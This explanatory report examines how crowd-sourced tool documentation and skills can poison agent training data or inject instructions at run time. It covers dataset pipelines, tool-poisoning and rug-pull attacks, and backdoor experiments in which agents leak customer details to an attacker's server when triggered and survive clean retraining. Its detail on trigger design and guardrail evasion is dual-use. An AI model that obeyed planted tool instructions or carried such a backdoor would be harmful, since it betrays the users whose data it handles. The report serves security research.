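# Poisoning risks in crowd-sourced tool documentation used to train agent models

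## Tool documentation and what it means to poison it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, using other software to do things like search the web, edit files or query a database. Each piece of software the model can use is called a tool. The model learns about tools by reading tool documentation, which is any text that describes what a tool does and how to call it, from a one-line description to the full specification of a web service. The company that built the agent writes some of this documentation, and strangers write much of the rest and publish it in registries, which are public catalogues where people submit tools, software packages or documentation.

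The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for offering tools to agents. Under MCP, a program called a server offers one or more tools to any agent that connects to it. About a year after the launch, one catalogue, MCP Market, listed more than 18,000 servers, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Someone who corrupts an entry in such a catalogue may be able to change what an agent does without direct access to the agent, its model or its user's computer. The corrupted text can end up in the training data of a future model, or an agent can read it during a task.

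### A tool call from start to finish

A harmless weather tool is the main example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that covers tool calls. It has the following parts:

| Part | In the weather example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `get_weather` | The tool's publisher |
| Description | One sentence: the tool gets the current weather for a location | The tool's publisher |
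| Function schema | One required parameter, `location`, of type text, with a note that it takes a city name or a zip code | The tool's publisher |
| Call | `get_weather`, with `location` set to New York | The model |
| Reply | 72°F, partly cloudy | The publisher's program |

The function schema is the machine-readable part of the documentation. It gives the tool's name, its parameters and their types, and can also include a written description of each parameter.

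The application that runs the model first requests a list of tools from the weather server. It puts the name, description and schema into the model's context window (the text that the model can take into account at one time), together with the user's question about New York. The model can then answer directly or produce a call, which is a short piece of structured text. The model doesn't execute the call itself. The application forwards it to the server, which runs its code and returns a reply. The reply goes into the context window, and the model uses it to write an answer in ordinary English. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps.

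The model never receives a tool's code. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *TRUSTDESC* that the code stays on the application's side, so the model chooses a tool entirely by its description. OpenAI's guide recommends an "intern test", in which developers consider whether an intern could use the function correctly given only what the model gets. Like that intern, the model has only the documentation and cannot check who wrote it.

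The text's position in the context window also matters. Developers usually give a model its standing instructions in a system prompt, which models learn to treat as more authoritative than other input. OpenAI inserts function definitions into that system message, in a syntax it has trained its models on. According to Anthropic's guide for Claude, *Define tools*, the company's API builds a system prompt from the tool definitions and the developer's own instructions. A sentence by an unknown publisher can therefore end up right beside the instructions of the agent's owner. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) notes that the MCP description field has no length limit and no rules on content. Agent frameworks copy the field into the context word for word.

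Anthropic tells developers that a detailed description is by far the most important factor in how well a tool performs, and asks for at least three or four sentences on what the tool does, when to use it and when not to. Documentation works because models act on it, and an attacker who corrupted a description would exploit this.

Longer kinds of documentation work the same way. An API specification lists all the operations of a web service. A skill is a folder that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It contains a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts.

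### Three points at which a model meets the text

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, much of it from the public web. That text includes reference pages, repository files and forum answers about how to call a weather service.

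Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model with smaller and more selective data. It has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. For agents, these examples are often trajectories, which are records of an agent's steps on one task, including its tool calls and the replies. Another model, called the teacher model, often produces these trajectories, and the documentation it read can stay in them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make whatever earned the reward more likely. The model reads tool descriptions before each attempt, as it would in real use.

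The third place an agent encounters a tool's documentation is in the context window, when it loads the documentation to do a user's task.

Pretraining and both forms of fine-tuning change a model's weights, while reading a description in the context window does not. Corrupted text used in training can affect every copy of the model, including agents that never load the tool in question, and deleting the original page afterwards does not undo the effect. Corrupted text in the context window affects only the agents that load it, and the effect ends when they stop loading it. The exception is agents that keep notes or saved conversations between sessions, and Shaikh and Montaruli list persistence through such memory among an attacker's possible goals. Corrupted text in the context window can also work immediately, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for someone to train a model.

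### The terms

The usual terms follow this division between training and use. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The adversary corrupts this data so that the trained model behaves as they want.

Data poisoning can give a model a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the model might call the weather tool correctly thousands of times, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor. Data poisoning does not always produce a backdoor. NIST also describes targeted poisoning, which changes a model's behaviour on a small number of chosen queries, and it treats an attacker's tampering with the weights themselves as a separate case.

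Indirect prompt injection attacks a model while it is in use. The attacker plants instructions in material the model reads as it works, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands typed into a data field.

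Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection placed in a tool's description or schema. The name comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by the security company Invariant Labs, which showed that an agent would follow hidden instructions in the description of a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The name is misleading because the attack does not poison training data or change the model's weights. The word "tool" is also slightly misleading, since the agent does not have to call the poisoned tool. In one Invariant Labs experiment, the description of one server's tool changed how the agent used a trusted tool from another server. The two descriptions only had to be in the same context window.

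Definitions of tool poisoning vary slightly. Shaikh and Montaruli include instructions hidden in a tool's replies. Under the narrower definition, these are ordinary indirect prompt injection, because a reply is not documentation. The paper's totals therefore cover somewhat more than poisoned descriptions and schemas, although 26 of its 45 test scenarios target the description field.

Researchers mostly report results as an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Many studies count a success when the model produces the call the attacker hoped for, even if the call is never run. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the tools and sorted their successes by the strength of the evidence. Their overall rate was 22.9%. Of those successes, 64.9% showed only that the agent had sent the attacker's tool call, 23.0% also showed contact with the attacker's server,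 and 12.1% ended in the confirmed theft of a secret. If they had counted only confirmed thefts, their rate would have been about 2.8%. Readers who compare rates across studies therefore need to know what each study counted as a success.

Every test case used to calculate an attack success rate contains an attack, so the rate also doesn't estimate how often attacks happen. For a backdoor, a single rate isn't enough to describe the result, because the attacker also needs the model to behave normally without the trigger.

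### What the attacker can write, knows and wants

NIST classifies control over training data and control over resources that a model reads at the time of use as separate capabilities. A person who publishes tool documentation may get both with a single submission, or neither if no training pipeline collects the entry and no agent loads it.

Shaikh and Montaruli consider attacks at the time of use. Their attacker can write the tool's description, the descriptions of its parameters and the replies it returns, but cannot alter the system prompt, the user's messages, the agent framework's code or the model's weights. The attacker only has to publish a server that the victim installs, and needs no other access to the victim's machine. Huang and colleagues also consider attackers who compromise a server that people already use. They assume that users approve tool calls without looking closely,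 a habit that security researchers call approval fatigue.

An attacker's knowledge can range from complete access to a model's weights to almost nothing. Someone who submits documentation to a public registry normally knows little about training, including which developers will collect the page, what filters they will apply and how many other texts they will include with it. The submitter knows much more about how models will use the documentation, because the formats and many of the models are public. They can therefore test a description before publishing it.

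NIST groups attackers' aims under four headings, all of which fit the weather tool. The attacker may want the agent to fail (availability), act on a false forecast (integrity), give away private information along with the request (privacy), or do something its developer has tried to prevent (misuse). The aim may also be commercial gain. Ye and colleagues describe an attacker who runs a paid service and simply wants agents to choose it more often.

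### Four hard cases

Suppose the weather tool used to take a city name and now takes a latitude and longitude, but its page still describes the old form. An agent that follows the page will make bad calls. The page is harmful but not poisoned, because NIST's definition of poisoning requires an adversary. A reviewer who finds a wrong parameter cannot tell from the page alone whether somebody forgot to update it or made it wrong on purpose. The symptoms often differ, however. An outdated page tends to cause visible errors, which the Model Context Protocol recommends passing back to the model so that it can correct its call, while an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has good reason to keep the tool working.

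A description that only promotes its tool is harder to classify. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences for MCP, lists a "preference manipulation attack", in which promotional wording biases an agent towards one tool when safer or more suitable ones are available. Ye and colleagues call this implicit tool poisoning, as opposed to explicit poisoning, which uses planted instructions. In their real-world example, two servers both look up programming documentation. One had a description full of superlatives, along with rules that pushed models to use it for any code-related task, and a model could choose it even when the user had asked for the other server by name.

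Superlatives alone are advertising. They can distort a model's choices, but they give it no instruction, so they aren't tool poisoning in the strict sense. The label seems fair for rules that lead a model to override the user's stated choice, at least if the publisher intended that effect. The distinction doesn't depend on whether a sentence is descriptive or imperative, because Anthropic asks publishers to write down when a model should use their tool, and an honest answer can look very much like an instruction.

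The next case is a truthful description of a malicious program. The page explains that the tool returns the weather, and it does, but its code also copies files from any computer on which it runs. This is ordinary malware, and the documentation has not misled the model about how to call the tool. Even a perfect check of the text for planted instructions would find nothing. Microsoft's *MCP03*, a guide to tool poisoning, compares the attack to a browser extension that checks spelling but secretly sends the user's passwords elsewhere. The comparison conveys the betrayal but fits malware better, because the extension does its damage through code, whereas in tool poisoning the text does the damage and the code may be harmless. Ye and colleagues analyzed real attacks and found that attackers rarely put malicious code in tools, and they suggest that good malware detection is the reason.

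MCP lets a publisher attach labels to a tool, such as a hint that it only reads data. If a tool with that label deletes files, its documentation is false, and an application that skips its confirmation step for read-only tools will have relied on it. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) warned on its blog that an untrusted server can supply false labels, and that anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code). A false label is deception through documentation, but it is not prompt injection, because it can mislead the application without giving the model any instruction.

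In the last kind of poisoning, someone edits a sound documentation page after it has been approved. Invariant Labs named this a rug pull. Microsoft (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a finance team's agent uses an approved outside service to check the bank details on invoices. A developer later changes the tool's description but not its name or user-facing summary, and the agent starts sending out invoice records that nobody asked it to share. Microsoft states that the scenario reflects techniques observed in 2026.

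Tool poisoning can begin with an edit to a page that was sound, and reasonably approved, before the change. "Safe" therefore describes a version of a text, not a page or publisher. The protocol expects tool lists to change because honest publishers need to update them, so a change doesn't prove an attack. Training data has the same problem. NIST describes datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, where an attacker can buy a lapsed domain and replace the content after the list's compiler has looked at it.

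### The argument in five premises

The worry about training can be stated as an argument. If the following five premises hold for tool documentation, a stranger could plausibly change how a widely used agent model behaves:

1. Outsiders can write the text.
2. Training pipelines collect it and keep it.
3. A small amount is enough to change the trained model.
4. The effect survives later training.
5. Defenders would probably miss it.

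Each of the five premises has some general support in NIST, mostly from older studies and none of it specific to tool documentation. Public registries make the first premise easy to accept. On the second, developers commonly gather training data from many public sources, but that does not establish that they keep any particular registry page after filtering. On the third, poisoning may need only a relatively small portion of a dataset, though in a web-scale dataset that could still be a great many documents. On the fourth, backdoors persisted through fine-tuning and safety training, but in models that attackers had tampered with directly. On the fifth, finding poisoned samples in a large corpus "may be very difficult".

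NIST considers poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process. The cases it documents involve an early chatbot, a spam filter and a malware classifier, all of which kept learning from new input after release.

The attack reaches the model only if the first two premises hold. The fourth matters most for text that enters in pretraining, because several training stages follow, and hardly at all for text that enters in the last round of fine-tuning. The third and fifth can hold to varying degrees, and they interact because an attacker who needs more text gives a defender more to notice.

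When an agent only reads the text at the time of use, the first and fifth premises matter as much as before. The second and fourth no longer apply, because there is no training for the text to enter or survive. Instead of the second, the attacker needs somebody to install the tool or an agent to select the page. The third now depends on whether a single description in the context window is enough to turn the model away from its user's request.

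## How contributed documentation becomes training data

The first two premises were that outsiders can write tool documentation and that training pipelines collect and keep it. Several teams have described how they built training data for agents in enough detail to test both premises.

### ToolLLM and Gorilla

In 2023, openly available models were poor at using tools, and researchers wanted a cheap way to produce examples for them to imitate. For *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) downloaded the documentation of 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers list web services for other programmers to use. They counted each operation of a service, such as fetching a forecast, as one API. Many of the APIs were unreliable and returned errors, so they kept only 16,464, which was still ten times as many as in the largest earlier collection they list.

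Qin and colleagues then gave ChatGPT the documentation of a few APIs at a time and had it write requests that a user might make. Next, they gave it the same documentation, formatted as function definitions, and had it try to fulfil each request by calling the real services. They kept the 126,486 successful attempts and used them to fine-tune LLaMA, an open model from Meta. The documentation therefore influenced both the requests in the training data and the way ChatGPT tried to fulfil them.

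*ToolGate* (2026), a paper on verifying tool calls, reports that later researchers have widely used the resulting dataset, ToolBench, as a data source. A description posted on RapidAPI in 2023 may therefore have influenced models whose developers never looked at RapidAPI.

Gorilla, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the public directly for documentation, but trained its first model without those contributions. In *Gorilla* (2023), Patil, Zhang and colleagues describe fine-tuning a LLaMA model on entries from three public catalogues of machine-learning models. They took the 20 most downloaded models in each category from one of these catalogues, Hugging Face. Two days after releasing this dataset, the project published instructions for contributing to a second collection, API Zoo.

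Under Gorilla's contribution guide, anyone could write a structured file with an API's name, the exact call, its arguments and a description of at most 20 words. The contributor then opened a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. People could also just send a link to a documentation page, and the project would produce the entry from it, though the project warned that the entry might contain errors.

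There is no public evidence that anyone trained a model on API Zoo entries. In 2024, Gorilla's developers still listed a model with "community contributed APIs" as a plan, and kept the contributed entries in a separate folder from the data behind their first models. They later called API Zoo a rich data source for training and fine-tuning, but named no model that had used it. They also gave no access to the training data of a later model, OpenFunctions-v2, so outsiders cannot check whether it included API Zoo entries. API Zoo is therefore good evidence for the first premise but only suggests that the second is true.

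### Toucan, stage by stage

In October 2025, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues published Toucan, a dataset of about 1.5 million trajectories built from the documentation of real MCP servers. They first crawled GitHub and Smithery, a public registry, for the specification files of about 2,800 servers. Each file describes a server and defines its tools in machine-readable form. Two rounds of filtering left 495 servers with more than 2,000 tools in total.

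In the second stage, five open models read the specifications and wrote tasks that required up to three tools. Smithery's usage figures guided the choice of servers. The researchers also picked 25 representative servers by hand, the only step they describe in which people chose individual servers. One of the five models then scored all the tasks. In the fourth stage, three teacher models carried out the tasks by calling the real tools. In the fifth, the researchers filtered the trajectories with a set of rules and used one of the teachers as a judge.

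| Filter | What it checks | Does it look for malice? |
|---|---|---|
| Access (about 2,800 servers to 871) | An agent can reach the server over the internet without a third party's password or key | No |
| Function test (871 to 495) | The tools answer test questions without errors | No |
| Personal data | Specification files contain no common patterns of personal information | No, only for privacy problems |
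| Task scores | Six ratings from 1 to 5, including how hard it is to choose the right tools, how realistic the task is and how easily someone could verify the answer | No |
| Trajectory rules | The agent connected and called a tool, no reply failed, and no local file path appears | No, though the last rule could remove some harmful trajectories by chance |
| Trajectory scores | The agent used the required tools in the right order, finished the task and took no needless steps | No, though a needless step could be a symptom of an attack |

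The function test removes broken tools, but a malicious tool can work properly. A carefully made malicious server may therefore be more likely to survive than the overall survival rate of 18% suggests.

The last two filters might catch a crude attack, because an agent that did something unrelated to its task would score badly for conciseness. This protection is weak for two reasons. The models that wrote the tasks and decided which tools each task required had read the same descriptions as the teacher models. If a description misled both, the trajectory could match the task perfectly. The judge is also a language model, so text inside a trajectory could in principle influence it.

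The pipeline may also copy a publisher's tool description into thousands of training examples. Each example includes the tools that the agent had available, and the dataset's 1,527,259 trajectories come from 495 servers, an average of more than 3,000 per server. The number for any one server could be far from that average.

Xu and colleagues selected about 119,300 of the best-scoring examples for their own fine-tuning. Some 40,000 of these teach a model to recognize that none of its available tools can do the job. They contain tool documentation but no tool calls, so a tool's documentation can appear in training even where no agent used the tool. Training on the selection raised the score of the largest model they tested, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, from 61.7% to 70.5% on a standard function-calling test.

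The researchers collected the specifications in June 2025 and released the dataset publicly. They promise to remove an entry if its legitimate owner asks, which helps with ownership disputes, but a malicious publisher is unlikely to ask. If Smithery deleted a harmful server, its description would remain in the dataset until somebody noticed, and in any copies people had already downloaded.

### Training on tools that never run

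Calling real servers is slow and expensive, and some developers use the documentation without running the tools. *Kimi K2* (2025) is the Chinese company Moonshot AI's technical report on its trillion-parameter model. The developers took more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub and had language models invent over 20,000 more. They generated thousands of agents with different sets of tools, along with tasks and written criteria for success. A simulator produced the tools' replies, and the developers also used real sandboxes in areas such as coding. A judge model compared each trajectory with the criteria, and the developers used only the successful trajectories for supervised fine-tuning.

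The report describes the collected documentation as high-quality but doesn't explain how the developers chose it. The judge checks whether the agent succeeded at its task, which is also a test of quality. The invented tools limit outsiders' influence, since only about one tool in eight came from the public, but the report doesn't give the share of trajectories that used the public tools.

In a simulation, a truthful description of a malicious program, one of the hard cases above, is harmless because nobody runs the program. But simulation makes false documentation harder to notice. If the weather tool's page gives the wrong parameters, a real server will probably return an error. A simulator that relies on the page may accept the wrong call and return a plausible forecast, so the call appears to have succeeded.

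*K2-Horizon* (2026), a separate project from Kimi K2, documents a similar pipeline in more detail. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The team crawled every server listed on Smithery and had a language model write an analysis of each one's purpose and tools. The team kept servers that an agent could reach without an enterprise purchase or a private key. It then sent realistic inputs to each tool and kept the tools that returned real data without errors.

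These are much the same two tests that Xu and colleagues used. The written analysis comes closest to a review, since a model reads every entry and describes its purpose. But the team reports using the analysis to match servers to work tasks from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, and doesn't mention searching it for suspicious content.

Because live servers were unstable at scale, a language model simulated the tools' replies in the training examples, using the same server documentation as the model that wrote the tasks. The earlier function test offers some protection against false documentation, because the tools had to work at least once. The team used the resulting trajectories in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model continues to predict text, but from more carefully chosen data.

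Models trained this way can also act as teachers, helping to produce training data for other models. Kimi K2 wrote some of Toucan's tasks, scored all of them and produced part of its trajectories. K2-Horizon's developers used later Kimi models as teachers for other kinds of data. Public tool documentation can therefore influence a model indirectly, through its teacher's behaviour. The next section covers what happens when a teacher's trajectories are poisoned.

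### Telling one server from another

The same server often appears in several catalogues under different names, so a pipeline that collects from all of them needs a way to recognize duplicates. For *MCP-Flow*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,166 servers with 11,536 tools from six marketplaces. They used a web agent to visit the pages and collect each server's configuration file, so the pipeline could add new servers with little human work. After comparing servers, they concluded that neither names nor publishers reliably identified duplicates, so they treated two servers as the same if their lists of tool descriptions were identical.

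The deduplication rule makes sense for removing repetition, since identical descriptions add no new information, but it does not show who wrote them. If someone republishes a trusted weather server with one sentence of a description changed, the rule counts the copy as a different server and does not mark either version as the original. A defender would also need provenance, meaning verifiable information about who published each version.

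Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the tool calls for their examples and applied three filters:

- They discarded requests that were too similar to the tool's description, because these made the choice of tool trivial.
- Two models each had to pick the right tool from three candidates, and the researchers dropped a request if both failed.
- A model graded the requests and calls for quality, and anything below 6 out of 10 was out.

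Two human annotators also reviewed each of 300 samples. They checked whether the task needed a tool and whether the chosen tool was the best of ten candidates, which it was in at least 96% of cases. An annotator might notice something strange in a sample, but neither check covered harm.

Only 356 of the 1,166 servers gave valid replies. The others still contributed requests and tool calls, so about 70% of the servers entered the dataset without passing the kind of function test that Toucan applied. Servers only had to start and list their tools, so the documentation was enough for these to be included.

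The researchers stored everything in local files, and they argue in their ethics statement that this lets future researchers avoid the security risks of connecting to outside servers. This is a fair precaution against malicious programs, but it doesn't protect against malicious descriptions, because the local files contain those descriptions.

An agent can also use MCP-Flow's training examples at run time, without being trained on them. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues found the five stored examples most similar to a user's request and added them to the system prompt of a closed model, which then made better tool calls.

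### Millions of skills

The supply of public documentation has grown quickly. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 public MCP tools on GitHub and Smithery between November 2024 and February 2026. Their publishers range from large software companies and banks to individual open-source developers. MCP-Flow's tool count equals less than 7% of that total. The share of new servers showing signs of AI-assisted creation rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Stein warns that tool creation may outgrow human oversight.

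Skills are more numerous still. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. By July 2026, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) had collected 3,797,117 skill files for *GitSkills* from 282,200 public repositories belonging to 195,841 accounts. This is a minimum, because GitHub's search does not index everything. Just over half the files are exact copies of another file in the collection. Skills have no official central registry, and people reuse them by copying folders between repositories without formal review. With so many accounts already publishing skills, the first premise is hardly in question for them.

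*K2-Horizon* shows that developers train on this material too. In one pipeline, the K2 Team crawled 184,000 skills from GitHub and a public catalogue, removed duplicates, and kept about 12,000 that were complete, clearly written and able to run offline in a container. An agent then built tasks around them. The team presents the offline requirement as a practical condition, but it also excludes skills that work only by contacting an outside server, some of which might be harmful.

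A second pipeline was far less selective. The team collected about 400,000 skill records from GitHub, a registry called ClawHub and other sources, and removing exact and near duplicates left about 160,000. It treated these skills as descriptions of real work and had models invent matching tasks, data and simulated tools. It labelled each skill by subject and quality and sampled more heavily from the better ones. The team calls skill files "diverse but noisy", meaning that those picked at random rarely fit together into a workflow. Researchers have found malicious skills in public registries, as a later section describes. Quality labels won't necessarily identify them, because a harmful skill can be clear and well organized.

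### The final check on an example

Every conversational example in K2-Horizon's data from mid-training onward must pass a program that checks its form. Each tool the agent calls must have a declaration with a name and a schema, and every call must match that declaration. The program also rejects examples in which the agent is stuck in a loop or that contain traces of a teacher model's formatting. The mid-training sources alone contain 13.8 million examples with tools and 747,000 distinct tool definitions, which is too many for people to read.

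*K2-Horizon* reports that before these checks existed, some tools had no declaration, some names didn't match, and some schemas were misleading about which arguments were allowed. The team blames these faults for early versions of the model often inventing tool calls. The faults were accidental, but the episode is direct evidence that bad tool documentation in training data can spoil a model's behaviour. The report does not give the number of faulty examples, so the episode can't be used to test the third premise, that a small amount is enough.

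One of the team's rules rejects an example if the model refers to an instruction that appears nowhere else in the example. The team introduced it because some teacher models kept mentioning a verbosity setting that no user had given them, a fault that affected 9.2% of examples in one batch. The rule would not apply to an instruction planted in a tool description, because that instruction does appear in the example. Most of the team's rules began with a fault that someone had noticed, and an attack that nobody noticed would not lead to a rule.

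The team also changed much of the wording that outsiders had written, randomizing tool names, parameter names and descriptions in its search and general tool-use data. This was meant to make the model read the schema it is given instead of relying on a memorized call. It could weaken poisoning that depends on a particular name or phrase. It may also make models depend more on the documentation they read at the time of use, which would be a drawback if that documentation is corrupted.

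A tool description can appear in a training example without the model learning to repeat it. In supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a model to imitate only the assistant's part of the conversation, and the tool documentation is background. A planted instruction would therefore matter mainly if the teacher model that wrote the assistant's responses had acted on it.

### What closed laboratories do not disclose

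These pipelines support the second premise for several models with public weights. Their developers collected public documentation, kept a substantial part of it, and trained on examples made from it. None of the developers describes screening tool documentation for malicious content. A later section covers security scanners that do this.

The K2 Team notes that developers of open-weight models rarely release the data behind them. The Kimi K2 report describes its 3,000 public tools only in outline. When Xu and colleagues compared existing datasets, they could not find the origin of the tool documentation in Nvidia's public set of 310,051 trajectories. Two other datasets in the comparison used only invented tools, so not every pipeline uses documentation written by strangers.

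Datasets also pass from one developer to another. The K2 Team added 30 public datasets with 16.6 million accepted examples, including a later collection of agent data from Nvidia. It recorded each dataset's version and applied its own checks of form, but still relied on other people's choices of sources.

Much less is known about the companies that sell the most capable models. OpenAI has trained its models on function definitions but doesn't disclose who wrote them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a list of the registries, if any, it takes tool documentation from. Like the open developers, these companies need a wide variety of tools for training, and public registries are a cheap source. But they can also afford to invent tools, hire people to write documentation or use material from business partners, and they may run undisclosed security checks.

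Pretraining is similarly hard to assess for closed models, because only the company can check whether a malicious registry page was in the data. K2-Horizon's pretraining data is public, so a researcher who finds such a page can search for it there.

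## Poisoning that changes the trained model

A pipeline like Toucan's ends with a model learning to imitate whatever trajectories have survived the filters. Two experiments on agents test the third and fourth premises of the argument about training, which were that a small amount of corrupted text is enough to change the model and that the change survives later training. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned the fine-tuning of agents that serve customers or operate websites in *Malice in Agentland*. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the web text used in pretraining, then trained the models on clean data until they could work as agents.

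### A policy with a switch

Boisvert and colleagues describe an agent by its policy, π, a rule that takes what the agent observes, o, and gives its next action. The observation can include a web page, a tool's reply or the user's instructions. If t is the trigger, a backdoored policy has two cases:

- π(o) = π†(o) if o contains t
- π(o) = π⋆(o) otherwise

Here π⋆ is the normal policy, which carries out the user's task, and π† is the malicious one. Since the attacker needs both lines to hold, the researchers report two rates for each model. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent sent private information to the attacker's server, and the task success rate is the share of tasks it completed.

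The researchers used two standard tests, τ-bench and WebArena. In τ-bench, the agent works for a shop or an airline and uses tools to look up and change customers' orders or bookings, while another language model plays the customer. In WebArena, the agent operates websites. They ran 115 shop tasks and 165 web tasks, mostly with small open models, namely versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

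### A hundred bad examples

The simplest attack was to supply poisoned trajectories directly. For the shop, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted 500 training tasks ten times each, and the researchers kept about 4,000 successful trajectories. They added poisoned trajectories in which the agent leaked the customer's details when the trigger appeared, then carried on with the task. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture.

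The attack never worked with 40 poisoned trajectories, and it worked in 1.0% of tasks with 80. With 100, or 2.5% of the clean data, it worked in 97.1%. The web agents' clean data consisted of 45,000 single steps, and 225 poisoned steps was the smallest number that had any effect. With 454, about 1% of the clean data, the attack success rate was 99.1%.

The jump is so steep that a developer who tested a model just below the threshold would see almost nothing wrong. Ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning above the threshold either, because the poisoned models completed about as many tasks as models trained on clean data.

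Only the smallest model was less vulnerable to the attack. With 200 poisoned trajectories, the attack success rate was 47.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 99.7% for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

The attack's success depended more on what the attacker wanted the agent to do. When the researchers replaced the leak with an action that sent the agent to another website, the attack success rate fell to 69% and task success to 5%. A leak adds one call and leaves the task intact, but being sent to another site usually prevents the agent from finishing. The wording of the trigger also mattered. At a 5% poisoning rate, the web agents learned a trigger that read like normal page text in 98.2% of cases, but a random-looking string of similar length in only 8.4%. A filter that searches for strange strings would therefore tend to catch the less effective attacks.

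### When the teacher misbehaves

An attacker who cannot add trajectories to a dataset may still be able to change the teacher model's inputs while it generates the trajectories. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. It is the closest match to the position of someone who publishes a tool, because the attacker controls only a website or a tool, not the dataset.

In the shop, the researchers planted an instruction to send the customer's details to an outside server. They put it in the reply of a tool that seemed to keep compliance records. The teacher followed it, producing 200 poisoned trajectories in a set of 4,000. On the web, the instruction was in pages the teacher visited. Copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explored the sites, inferred what task each stretch of browsing might have served, and discarded trajectories that made little sense. Even after filtering,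 1,242 of about 54,000 examples (2.3%) contained the malicious action.

| | Shop (Qwen 2.5, 7 billion) | Web (Llama 3.1, 8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of training data | 5% | 2.3% |
| Task success before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |
| Attack success with the instruction present, no poisoned training | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after poisoned fine-tuning | 100% | 91.7% |

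In these tests, the trigger was the planted instruction itself, which the researchers showed to the student model again. The student sometimes obeyed the instruction without the poisoned training, but with it, the student obeyed almost every time. The researchers use the fourth row of the table to answer the possible objection that this is simply indirect prompt injection.

The rise may overstate the effect of the poison. The lower rates seem to have been measured on the students before fine-tuning, when the web model could complete hardly any tasks, so some of the rise could come from the model getting better at carrying out instructions in general. A student fine-tuned on clean trajectories and shown the same instruction would be a better comparison.

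The planted instruction is also the trigger, so deleting every copy of it would leave the backdoor inactive until the attacker published the same text somewhere else.

### Clean training afterwards

Fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoor in tests by Boisvert and colleagues, who simulated someone downloading an already compromised model. They started with models trained on very high shares of poisoned data, 50% for the shop model and 25% for the web model, and fine-tuned them on clean examples. For the web model, these came from the original dataset with the malicious examples removed. After thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate was still above 90% for the shop model on τ-bench and 100% for the web model on WebArena.

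These are hard cases for a defender because the poison was so concentrated. The shop model's clean data was also a weak remedy, with only 70 airline trajectories among up to 5,000 examples of general tool use. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied the same threat in software-engineering agents. They found that a backdoor may be more likely to survive clean fine-tuning if it was strong to begin with, or if the weight changes from clean training don't work against it. A backdoor from a few stray trajectories may therefore be easier to remove than one from poisoned data that made up half the training set.

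Reinforcement learning had no effect in the one test Boisvert and colleagues ran. They started with the shop model trained on 5% poison and used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and favours those that score above their average. The 200 training tasks contained no trigger, and they rewarded the model only for completing the task.

| | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
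| Before reinforcement learning | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one pass through the tasks | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The trigger never appeared during training, and without it the agent never leaked anything, so there was no bad behaviour to correct. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked the customer's details and then finished the task would have earned the full reward. To correct the leak, a developer would need both tasks that happen to provoke it and a reward that penalizes it.

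### The defences they tried

Boisvert and colleagues also tested whether existing safety software would have caught the attacks. Before fine-tuning, they checked the training data with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag harmful content. The table gives the share of poisoned examples each model caught, followed by the share of clean examples it wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail | Direct poison, web | Direct poison, shop | Via the teacher, web | Via the teacher, shop |
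|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

AprielGuard produced the only good result, on the web data, where it caught more than two thirds of the poison without a false alarm. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shop data, apparently because customer-service conversations contain many addresses and card numbers. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught nothing when the data contained planted instructions, and the researchers suspect that the instructions influenced the guardrails too.

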